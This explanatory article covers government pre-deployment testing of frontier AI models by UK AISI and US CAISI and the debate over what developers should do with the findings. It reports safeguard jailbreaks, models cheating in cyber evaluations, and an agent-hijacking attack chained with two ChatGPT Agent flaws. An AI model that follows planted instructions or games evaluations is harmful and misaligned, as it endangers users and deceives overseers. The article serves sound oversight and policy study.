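# How developers respond to government pre-deployment evaluation results for frontier AI models

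## How governments test AI models before release

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or the protections around it, before its developer releases it to the public. Developers do most of this testing themselves. Since the winter of 2023–24, government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have also tested some of the most powerful models. They look for abilities that could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon, and for gaps in the protections meant to prevent such use.

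Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of developers train and release them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Government testers report their findings to the developer, and their role has mostly ended there. They have had no power to order a fix or stop a release. They have published some findings and kept others private. The value of this testing therefore depends largely on what developers do when a government tells them that something is wrong.

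### The two institutes and their agreements

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government made the taskforce permanent that November as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper presented to Parliament, states that the institute's mission is "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It argues that the state should test models because developers tested their own to no common standard, outsiders could not verify the results, and some national security questions require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

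The American institute was created the same month as a result of an executive order by President Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It too was originally called an AI Safety Institute, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, he also directed it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

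The office has since changed its name again. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that in 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The office now appears on the agency's website as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its agreements with developers predate that change, and CAISI remains the more familiar name. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

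Neither body can require developers to provide models, so both depend on voluntary agreements. In Britain, these began in 2023, when the leading companies pledged to the prime minister that they would give the taskforce priority access to their systems. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release, according to entries in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Later entries describe voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind (December 2025) and a partnership with Microsoft (May 2026) on high-risk capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience.

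The first American agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute would also research with the two companies how to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give them feedback on possible safety improvements. The American and British governments had already agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them.

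In May 2026 CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives details that the 2024 one lacked. The government had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had still not released. Testing could now take place in classified settings, and specialists from across the government could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The announcement's only statement about what should follow from a finding is that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements".

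### Capability evaluations and safeguard evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a simulated company network or answer questions that arise during a difficult biology experiment. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the developer's protections prevent people from misusing those abilities. These safeguards include refusals that the model learns in training, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring of use, and rules about who may hold an account. Experts test them by red teaming, which means playing the attacker and trying to make the system fail. They most want to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one.

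The two kinds of test leave a developer with different problems. A weak safeguard is a defect, usually in a part of the system that the developer can change without rebuilding the model. If testers share a working attack, engineers can train the model or the classifier to resist it. They may do this badly or too late, but they at least know what a repair would be. In October 2024, the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* cited feedback on specific attacks, which a developer could then protect against, as an example of how outside testing makes systems safer.

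A dangerous capability has no comparable flaw to fix. A model uses the same skill to find a flaw in a program whether it is helping a thief or the program's owner, and much the same is true in biology. A developer that removed the skill would lose what customers pay for. It can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering the training data. The AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that such filtering was effective for protein models with freely downloadable weights, though further training might undo it. But filtering comes too late for a model that is already trained and awaiting release. The developer can restrict that model to selected users, hold it back, strengthen its safeguards, or accept the risk and release it.

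How a developer should choose among these depends on how much capability is too much, and a test score alone cannot settle that. UK AISI acknowledged this in 2024 and said it wanted governments and companies to agree on capability thresholds, levels of ability that would trigger particular precautions, and to define in advance which test results would count as crossing them. It described this as a long-term ambition. Until agreed thresholds exist, developers must decide for themselves what the measurements in a capability report imply, whereas a safeguard report gives them something like a list of repairs.

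Weak safeguards are a serious problem only when the model is capable of helping an attacker. This is one reason the institutes want to test both the capabilities and the safeguards of the same model.

### One test from start to finish

The British institute's 2024 account describes the stages of a test, though the institute called parts of the scheme a work in progress and an "ideal end state".

UK AISI concentrated on testing models likely to match or beat the best then available, which it judged partly by the amount of computation used in training, since this tends to rise with ability. Developers often want to release a model soon after they grant access, and deadlines make careful work harder, so the institute did much of its work before it had access. It wrote down its methods, scoring rules, points of comparison and the form of its eventual report, and had its research directors and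 outside advisers criticise them. It called this *preregistration*, a term from experimental science, where researchers commit to a method before they see the data. Only the final prompts and settings had to wait, because testers must find these by working with the model itself.

Government testers ask for more access than an ordinary customer gets. They want both the version the developer plans to release and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests. If a model refuses to help with a weapon, the refusal shows that the safeguard worked on that occasion, but not how much help the model could give someone who later got around it. UK AISI also asked to be able to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, and hold regular technical talks with the company's own evaluators. Developers in the US similarly often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards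 or none, according to NIST.

The institute keeps this work confidential by giving each company and each exercise a code name and limiting internal access to people on a named list.

Testing itself proceeds in tiers, and the institute moves up a tier when the quicker tests turn up something concerning or surprising.

Tier 1 tests are automated. They are broad but support only weak conclusions. The model being tested answers sets of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by human specialists. The model being tested may also act as an agent, using software tools to work through a long task. In a typical cyber exercise, it must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. The tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time the institute takes to check the results and write them up.

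Tier 2 takes one to two weeks. Staff now test the model by hand, devise new attacks, review individual successes and failures, and bring in some expert red teaming.

Tier 3 can take several weeks. It includes full expert red teaming and sometimes an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well one group of people does with the AI system and another does with only existing tools, such as internet search.

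Testing a model that triggered all three tiers in turn would therefore take more than a month, which is a long time when the developer may already have set a launch date. There is also nothing to prompt further testing if the initial automated tests miss a dangerous ability, and the institute listed such false negatives among its open scientific questions.

Testers can easily miss an ability, because a model may fail a task that was poorly phrased or that it was given clumsy tools for, when a more patient attacker would have gotten a better result. Testers call the effort to draw out a model's full ability *elicitation*. UK AISI tries different prompts, extra training and supporting software, and it tunes these methods on separate tasks from the ones it scores so that the results don't overstate the model's ability. In 2024 it admitted that it was a long way from finding the most a determined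 user could get a model to do. In mid-2026 it showed that measured capability changes when testers let an agent use more computing power, and in July it reported cheating by models in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, and testers need to check how a model achieved a high score.

Testers often receive the final version of a model late. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version similar enough to the one the public will get, but acknowledged that nobody had yet defined "similar enough". In November 2025 it published findings on the behaviour of a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Findings about a snapshot apply to the released model only insofar as the developer made no important changes before release.

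Finally, the institute reports to the developer, ideally with enough time to act before the release. The developer needs enough detail to fix the problem, but the institute does not want to reveal its whole method, because a developer that knew the test could prepare for it. The developer then decides what to fix and whether to go ahead. The 2024 scheme has no fixed stage for a retest, in which the same evaluator would test the configuration that will go to the public after the fixes are made. Given the durations above, it is hard to see where a retest would fit.

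The public learns about the findings at the end, if at all. The developer usually issues a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, and may mention the government's findings there. The institutes can also publish their own reports.

### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December 2024. The model is long obsolete, but the exercise is a useful example because NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes it in some detail. Each institute ran its own tests during a limited period of early access. The tests covered cyberattack skills, biology, and software and AI development, and compared o1 with four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency helped the American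 institute with the cyber tests. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release and published them on 18 December.

The US and UK tests gave opposite results on how o1's cyber skills compared with those of other models. US testers gave o1 40 publicly available challenges, and it solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best comparison model. It solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. UK testers used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On those at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%.

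In other tests, o1 mostly matched the other models or did worse. In US AISI's tests of how well it could improve other AI models, o1 averaged 48% on a scale where 100% was the best human result, while the best comparison model averaged 49%. In UK AISI's software engineering tests, it succeeded half the time, compared with 67% for the best comparison model. It did about as well as the others on biology questions, and better when it had specialised software. The biology results come only from US AISI because UK AISI chose not to publish its own.

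The disagreement over cyber skills may not mean much, because the institutes used different problems and warned that the smaller gaps might be within the margin of error. The copy of o1 they received also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their own software to help it recover, and they noted that a better-tuned version might well score higher. They called the findings preliminary, citing limited time and resources.

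The published overview of the o1 tests covers only capability evaluations, so it identifies no broken safeguard for OpenAI to repair. The model's scores were broadly on a par with those of models already on the market, which gave OpenAI no obvious reason to delay release. The institutes drew no conclusion about whether OpenAI should release o1, and the overview mentions no change that OpenAI made because of the tests. The exercise worked reasonably well as a way for a government to learn about a new model, but it provides almost no evidence that testing changes what developers do, because the results gave OpenAI so little to act on.

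### Who receives the results, and who decides

The institutes passed no verdict on o1 as a matter of policy. In its 2023 paper the UK government wrote that the new institute was not a regulator, would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The paper also said that an evaluation was neither a pass/fail test nor a condition for deployment. A year later UK AISI added a scientific reason, writing that it thought the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to serve as certification, meaning a confident assurance that a given system is safe. Parliament could give the institute more authority, but that would not make the tests more reliable.

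Even so, the British government expected from the outset that developers would act on the results, though it set no penalty for those that did not. In the same paper's passage on cooperation with industry, ministers wrote that they were working out ways for companies to respond to the institute's findings, "taking action where governments identify potential risks".

The developer needs the results first, but others may also see them. The British institute committed to sharing findings, where appropriate, with policymakers, regulators, companies, other governments and the public. In the United States, officials from several agencies take part in the tests, so the results spread within the government even if they are not published.

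In December 2026, developers in both countries still normally decided whether to release a model, but the American government had become more involved in the decision. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), made the director of the NSA responsible for determining which models have cyber abilities that merit special handling. The order also calls for a voluntary framework for early government access to models. Officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order disclaims any authority for compulsory licensing, but earlier in the year the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

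In September, the US administration also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report was carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already withheld the latest version of Mythos, one of its most powerful models, from the institute without giving a reason. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports two such refusals by Anthropic within a month. The administration dropped its request a few weeks later, in October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The episode showed that the British arrangement depends on little more than developers'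 goodwill and now, apparently, Washington's as well.

CAISI has become somewhat less independent of the White House. In the spring the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage it, and in October the administration was planning to move three of its senior staff to the White House to report to them, according to a news report summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports on particular systems had stopped appearing. The Associated Press found in November that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It does still issue guidance, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on its draft for uplift studies. That draft covers how to run a test, so outsiders can't learn from it how any model performed or what its developer was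 told.

The newest arrangements again rely on the companies. On 3 December 2026, officials met six firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to discuss a voluntary accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the firms agreed to form internal teams and each hire their own external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models.

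## Three views of what test results should lead to

Most people in this debate agree that governments should test frontier models, but they disagree about what should happen after a bad result. Some would leave the response to the developer, as both institutes have mostly done so far. Others want a public authority that can order a fix or stop a release. A third group thinks the first problem is that nobody has agreed what counts as a bad result, and wants published criteria and outside assessors. These positions overlap, and people move between them. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic mainly defended voluntary cooperation in 2025, but both were asking for common standards by the summer of 2026.

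### Leave the fix to the developer

UK AISI made the fullest early case for this position in its 2024 account of its own methods. It declined to certify models as safe because a test score does not by itself show how much risk a model poses. To judge that risk, evaluators must work out how a capability could lead to harm, such as how skill at writing code could lead to an attack on critical infrastructure. The institute had only begun this work. It could not test some of these routes to harm directly because the experiments would be dangerous, so it used substitute tasks and then had to check that they were good substitutes. Part of the risk also depends on factors outside the model, which tests of the model cannot measure. A government pass mark based on this evidence would imply more certainty than the testers had.

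Testers also need cooperation that a company would hesitate to give an opponent. UK AISI wanted to see developers' internal test results to calibrate its own. It also raised the possibility of guarantees that a company would not log the testers' work, since logs could reveal the tests. No law required any company to agree. If the testers could also block a launch, they might have to deal with a company's lawyers instead of its engineers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposed turning UK AISI into a regulator for a similar reason, arguing that this would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body.

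The developer also knows the system better than outside testers do, because it built the system and they see it for a few weeks. The developer understands how the refusal training, classifiers and monitoring fit together, and which repairs would also turn away legitimate customers, so its engineers are probably the best people to choose a repair. UK AISI accordingly described the outside evaluator as a "constructive partner" whose work gives companies a reason to make their best efforts. CAISI's phrase "voluntary product improvements" expresses much the same idea. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed this approach in September 2025, when each published an account of working with the two institutes to strengthen its safeguards.

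The British government maintains that the approach works. In an April 2026 statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, it said that UK AISI had tested over 30 models and that its findings had led to "tangible changes" before deployment. That may well be true, but the number of models tested doesn't show how many problems were fixed.

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, gave the most developed political defence of the arrangement in July 2026, in oral evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He asked MPs to judge it by what it obtained. He said he knew of no country outside the United States where a statute had secured access to models before deployment. Britain could examine closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, which he said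 no other country outside the United States could do. He attributed this access to "state capacity", meaning a public institute good enough that companies chose to work with it. Narayan did not rule out legislation, but he wanted its advocates to explain why Britain should replace a mechanism that was providing access with one that might not.

He also thought a test could be worth running even if the developer ignored the result. UK AISI shares what it learns with national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which can use it to protect essential services. Very capable models from China are spreading openly, beyond the reach of British law, so Narayan thought it unrealistic to rely on stopping models and wanted the country to make itself harder to attack. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record, a minister had similarly told the House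 of Lords in June that the government had advised companies and regulators on precautions after UK AISI tested Anthropic's newest models.

The arrangement is weakest when the developer and tester disagree. The developer loses revenue by waiting, may lose customers to a rival, and alone decides whether to release the model. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP on the committee, suggested to Narayan that Britain could not stop a model from being released, and the minister conceded this.

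The immaturity of the science is also a weaker argument than it seems. One successful attack can show that a safeguard is flawed, even though no number of failed attacks can show that it is sound. Uncertainty about testing is therefore a good reason to refuse to certify systems as safe, but a much weaker reason to let a company release a system with a serious vulnerability that both sides have seen. Access is supposed to justify leaving developers in charge, but Narayan himself called Britain's hold on it "very tenuous".

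### A safety board that can only recommend

Government bodies in some other fields also find faults and leave others to correct them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other forms of transport. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes to those who can make them, including regulators, manufacturers, operators and trade unions, but it cannot compel them to comply.

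Recipients of recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) usually act on them. The NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* lists more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967, with 82% closed in an "acceptable" status. Another 1,143 were open on 30 September 2025. The acceptance rate has changed little in decades. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008.

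In one recent case, a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, in September 2022, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators found that a small lock ring was missing from part of the tail's control system. Without the ring, a nut unscrewed in flight, and the pilot could no longer control whether the nose pointed up or down. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the manufacturer responded by telling mechanics to replace the ring whenever they took the part apart, warning operators about unapproved seals that made the part harder to assemble, and rewriting the assembly instructions. The board judged these steps adequate and closed the three recommendations in April 2026, more than three years after the crash. It says that closing a recommendation usually takes several years.

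A developer that receives a report of a broken safeguard is in roughly the same position as a manufacturer that receives a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB's record is decent evidence that a body can get most of its recommendations adopted without the power to enforce them. But the NTSB has several advantages that AI testers lack.

Most importantly, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works alongside regulators that can order changes, and it sends many of its recommendations to them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In March the board issued urgent recommendations about the surrounding airspace, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB. A manufacturer that rejects a recommendation also has to consider that the aviation regulator may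 later order the same change.

The board can do much less when the regulator is reluctant to act. Trains.com's *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's finding that the federal rail regulator had acted on five of 81 NTSB recommendations. Compliance was also incomplete after the Washington collision. The board made 50 recommendations in its final report, and six months later its chair was still calling for action on open ones (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

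The board also has a mandate from Congress, so an airline cannot choose whether the board investigates its crash. The board publishes its recommendations in a searchable database, which is how outsiders can know the acceptance rate. There is no comparable public list of what UK AISI and CAISI asked developers to change and what the developers did. The NTSB also decides for itself whether a response is good enough. The closest equivalent in AI testing would be a retest, but UK AISI's 2024 scheme had no fixed stage for one.

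Timing also makes the comparison harder. The board arrives after an accident has left wreckage and bereaved families and drawn public attention. AI testers must persuade a company to act on a harm that has not happened, perhaps a few days before a launch. A process that takes several years may suit an aircraft that will fly for decades, but a frontier model can be obsolete within a year.

The board gives every recommendation equal weight in the 82% figure, whether it concerns the wording of a manual or the redesign of an airport's airspace, so recipients could be accepting the cheap ones and resisting the expensive ones.

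The precedent does suggest a way to address the Tony Blair Institute's worry. In American transport safety, companies and witnesses deal with an investigative board that cannot order them to change anything, while a separate regulator can act on what the board learns. A government could likewise give test results legal force without giving the testers any power over a release.

### Give the results legal force

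Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued in its April 2026 article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that developers should no longer make the final decision to release a model. He wrote it after UK AISI broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and was unable to verify the final version.

Hashim objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that its safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked. He did not claim that the model was dangerous, and he allowed that OpenAI's repairs might hold and that its monitoring and account bans provided further protection. He thought that relying on the company's word might have been acceptable in 2023, but that by 2026 the models posed real risks to national security. He praised companies for giving outside evaluators access, but saw limited value in it if the evaluators could not verify that a model was safe to release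 and the company had no duty to listen to them.

He made the same point about Anthropic, which was then keeping its Mythos model from the general public. If Anthropic had wanted to release it as OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, nothing would have stopped it. The objection applies even when a developer behaves well, because the developer could behave differently with the next model.

The best argument in British parliamentary evidence for a statutory test is a brief one by Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), a transcript of oral evidence, he recommended learning from sectors in which a company must show that something is safe before deploying it. Authorities there can remove a product from the market and punish companies that do not comply.

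Such a rule would move the burden of proof to the developer. Government testers now have to find a fault in the time available and then persuade the developer to act on it. If they run out of time before finding one, the release goes ahead. Under Birtwistle's model, the developer would have to produce evidence that the model is safe, and a gap in that evidence would count against release. If the science is still too immature to show that a very capable model is safe, the developer could not sell it.

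In February 2026 the committee put this idea to the minister, Narayan. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which British regulators could block an AI system if they identified significant risks during its development. Narayan cited rules on automated decision-making and said regulators in most other areas assess compliance after release. Chakrabarti observed that AI, unlike medicines, has no real system of prior approval. Narayan replied that AI was much more like the internet than like a medicine (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He thought enforcing the law after release, together with UK AISI's work before release, was an appropriate starting point.

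Both comparisons are partly right. A medicine has a stated use, so a trial can measure whether it works and whom it harms, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no trial could cover them all. But a regulator could ask a narrower question without approving every use, such as whether a novice can get past the safeguards and obtain serious help with a biological weapon. That test looks more like a medicine trial, although it would still be hard to run.

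Other advocates of legislation stress the testers' lack of power. In the June Lords debate, a peer said that UK AISI had found ways around the guardrails of Anthropic's new models before their launch and that the company had released the public version anyway. The peer called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" and asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent launches. The minister answered that regulators in each sector were best placed to understand the risks there. In August, Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that UK AISI does not provide the necessary protection, because it can advise a company to reduce a risk but cannot make it cooperate, and has no powers to respond to a serious danger.

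A statute could also give testers more time. Maynard complained to Narayan that UK AISI had produced only interim results on two Anthropic models because its testing window was compressed. Narayan disputed the suggestion that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. A legal minimum testing period would make such disputes less likely.

Supporters differ over how much power a regulator should have. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute called in July for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single oversight body. In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address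 severe human rights risks*, the committee complained that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block those that posed unacceptable risks. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that high-risk systems might need approval before release. The committee was concerned with discrimination and privacy as well as catastrophic misuse, so its proposals would cover far more than the frontier models that UK AISI tests.

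Officials would have to decide which results justify using any of these powers, and the case for legal force is weakest on this point. They would first have to define what the law tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that a legal requirement would have to specify whether it covers only the underlying model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. The distinction matters because a model that is harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another.

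Products also change after approval. In *AI & Human Rights*, written for the law firm Brabners, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) point out that companies never release a final version of AI because they keep updating it. A regulator would have to decide which updates require a new test. Testing every update could delay the repair of a safeguard by weeks, but without any retesting, the approval would soon refer to an outdated version of the product.

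Regulators also need money and staff. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and several warned Parliament that statutory powers alone would not be enough, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Another difficulty for a British statute is that, as Narayan said, the main developers neither train their models in Britain nor are legally based there. Parliament could bar them from the British market, but they might launch late in Britain, or not at all, rather than give British testers more access.

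Finally, a government may have the power to stop a release but no settled standard for using that power. In June 2026, the US government stopped a release by restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 over a jailbreak whose seriousness Anthropic disputed. By the end of that month, both of the leading American developers were asking for clearer rules.

### Agree on standards and publish the evidence

Anthropic disagreed with the government about how severe the jailbreak was. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the company called the flaw "narrow" and said it gave no more help with malicious activity than other publicly available models did. When the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, Anthropic called for a "shared industry framework" for evaluating the severity of jailbreaks by consistent standards.

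The request is reasonable, because jailbreaks vary widely. A jailbreak may work on a single question or on almost any. It may take an expert several days to find, or it may be a piece of text that spreads online and that anyone can copy. Some give the user information that is already in a library, and a few might give real help with an attack. Computer security has a common ten-point scale for the severity of ordinary software flaws. A similar scale for jailbreaks could at least give developers and officials a shared definition of severity, even if they still disagreed about particular ratings.

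Anthropic's two defences show that much would depend on the design of the scale. A narrow jailbreak can still be very dangerous, depending on what it unlocks. The comparison with other public models is a bigger problem, although it makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If every developer used its rivals' products as the benchmark, each release could look harmless by comparison while the whole market became more dangerous. A framework written by the industry might well adopt that benchmark.

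OpenAI wanted a more predictable process, too. In late June it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but said that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, proposed an alternative in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because no state could match its expertise or its access to classified information. He wanted a stronger CAISI to do much of this work, so that policy would concentrate on preventing harm. Developers of the most capable systems would have to undergo independent audits, report serious incidents, meet strong security standards and protect whistleblowers.

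Lehane also wrote that democratic governments should make critical decisions about frontier safety, "not solely" the companies. This is close to Hashim's position, but Hashim wanted to take the release decision away from developers. Lehane did not specify what should happen if a model did badly in a federal test, so his proposal could leave that decision with them.

The proposal would also serve OpenAI's interests in other ways. Lehane wanted states to align their laws with those of California, New York and Illinois and to leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. A single federal process would spare the company 50 sets of rules, and a fixed timetable would protect it from a repeat of June. Lehane also gave a public reason for consistency, saying that the people who defend hospitals, power grids and government networks need advanced models before attackers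 get comparable ones. A slow or unpredictable test delays access for everyone, including these defenders.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an independent proposal by Mingyan Liu published by the Federation of American Scientists, looks more closely at who should check the government's own judgement. It examines President Trump's June order on AI, Executive Order 14409, under which national security officials use a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities. A model that crosses a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which receive it before the public does.

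Liu objected that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu also objected that the order contains no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so nobody can tell whether the government has chosen the right partners.

To deal with the NSA's double role, Liu proposed that the Defense Department designate qualified federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. They also already have secure facilities and suitable staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compared this to FedRAMP, the programme through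 which the US government authorises cloud services for its own use. Liu also wanted NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency.

The paper accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. Its case for the centres' independence is less convincing. They may have no financial stake in the developers' success, but several depend on the Defense Department for their work, and the NSA is part of that department. Their assessors might readily notice a technical error but hesitate to challenge the policy behind it. Under Liu's plan, the tests and the threshold could also stay classified, in which case the public would learn who qualifies for early access to a powerful model but not how the government decided that the model was powerful.

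*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises a broader objection to such secrecy, which is that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics. Publication would help reverse this, but it could also let developers prepare for the tests, and attackers can learn from a detailed account of a broken safeguard. Governments could publish the criteria, the results and the developer's response while keeping the test questions and working attacks private. That would probably satisfy most advocates of openness, although outsiders would still have to trust that the unpublished material was sound.

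Agreement may also take too long. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that governments had a significant role in defining thresholds for severe risk. More than two years later, the US government keeps its cyber threshold secret, and developers and officials recently could not agree on how severe one jailbreak was.

A standard also does not settle who must act on it. If developers may ignore a published threshold, they still decide for themselves, although the public can see more clearly what they have decided. Making the threshold binding turns it into law, and its supporters then need to answer the objections about updates, resources and jurisdiction. Better evidence would improve either a voluntary or a binding system, but it would not determine which to choose.

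### Where evidence could help

This disagreement is partly about values. Hashim objects to a private company making the final decision, and he could still object even if every company fixed every fault. People also disagree about how much delay a given gain in safety is worth. But the arguments also rest on factual claims that evidence could in principle test.

1. When government testers report a weakness in a model's safeguards, how often does the developer fix it before release? The count would have to include all the weaknesses that testers reported, and not only those that developers chose to mention. A high rate would support leaving repairs to developers.

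2. How often do those fixes survive a second attack by the same testers, on the version that the public will use? Frequent failures would undermine the claim that developers can judge their own repairs. If testers rarely get the chance to look, that would strengthen the case for a legal right to a retest.

3. Has a developer ever delayed, restricted or cancelled a release because a government test found a dangerous capability? The best evidence would be a plan that existed before the test and changed after it. A restriction that the company had already intended to impose would show very little.

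4. Do developers give testers less access when the government gains power over releases? Narayan and the Tony Blair Institute both have reason to fear this. The American interventions of 2026 offer a partial test, since CAISI's access before and after them can be compared.

5. Would two competent teams reach the same conclusion about the same model? The American and British institutes ranked o1's cyber skills differently in 2024. If testers still disagree that much, or cannot give one jailbreak similar severity ratings, a legal pass mark would be premature.

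6. Do developers repair faults that outsiders publish more quickly or more thoroughly than faults that governments report in private?

7. When a government has held back a model, what did the developer change before the release went ahead? A stronger safeguard would count in favour of legal powers. If the developer changed nothing, the public got only a delay, which might still have been useful if defenders used the time to prepare.

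## Do developers fix the weaknesses that testers report?

OpenAI and Anthropic say they fix the weaknesses that testers report. On 12 September 2025, each company published an account of what CAISI and UK AISI had found in its systems and how its engineers responded. Few public documents describe developers' responses to government findings in as much detail. In almost every case in the two accounts, the company reports that it fixed the weakness.

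### A one-day repair to ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, browses the web and operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two new vulnerabilities CAISI found in it. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged into.

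CAISI's team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked their use. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

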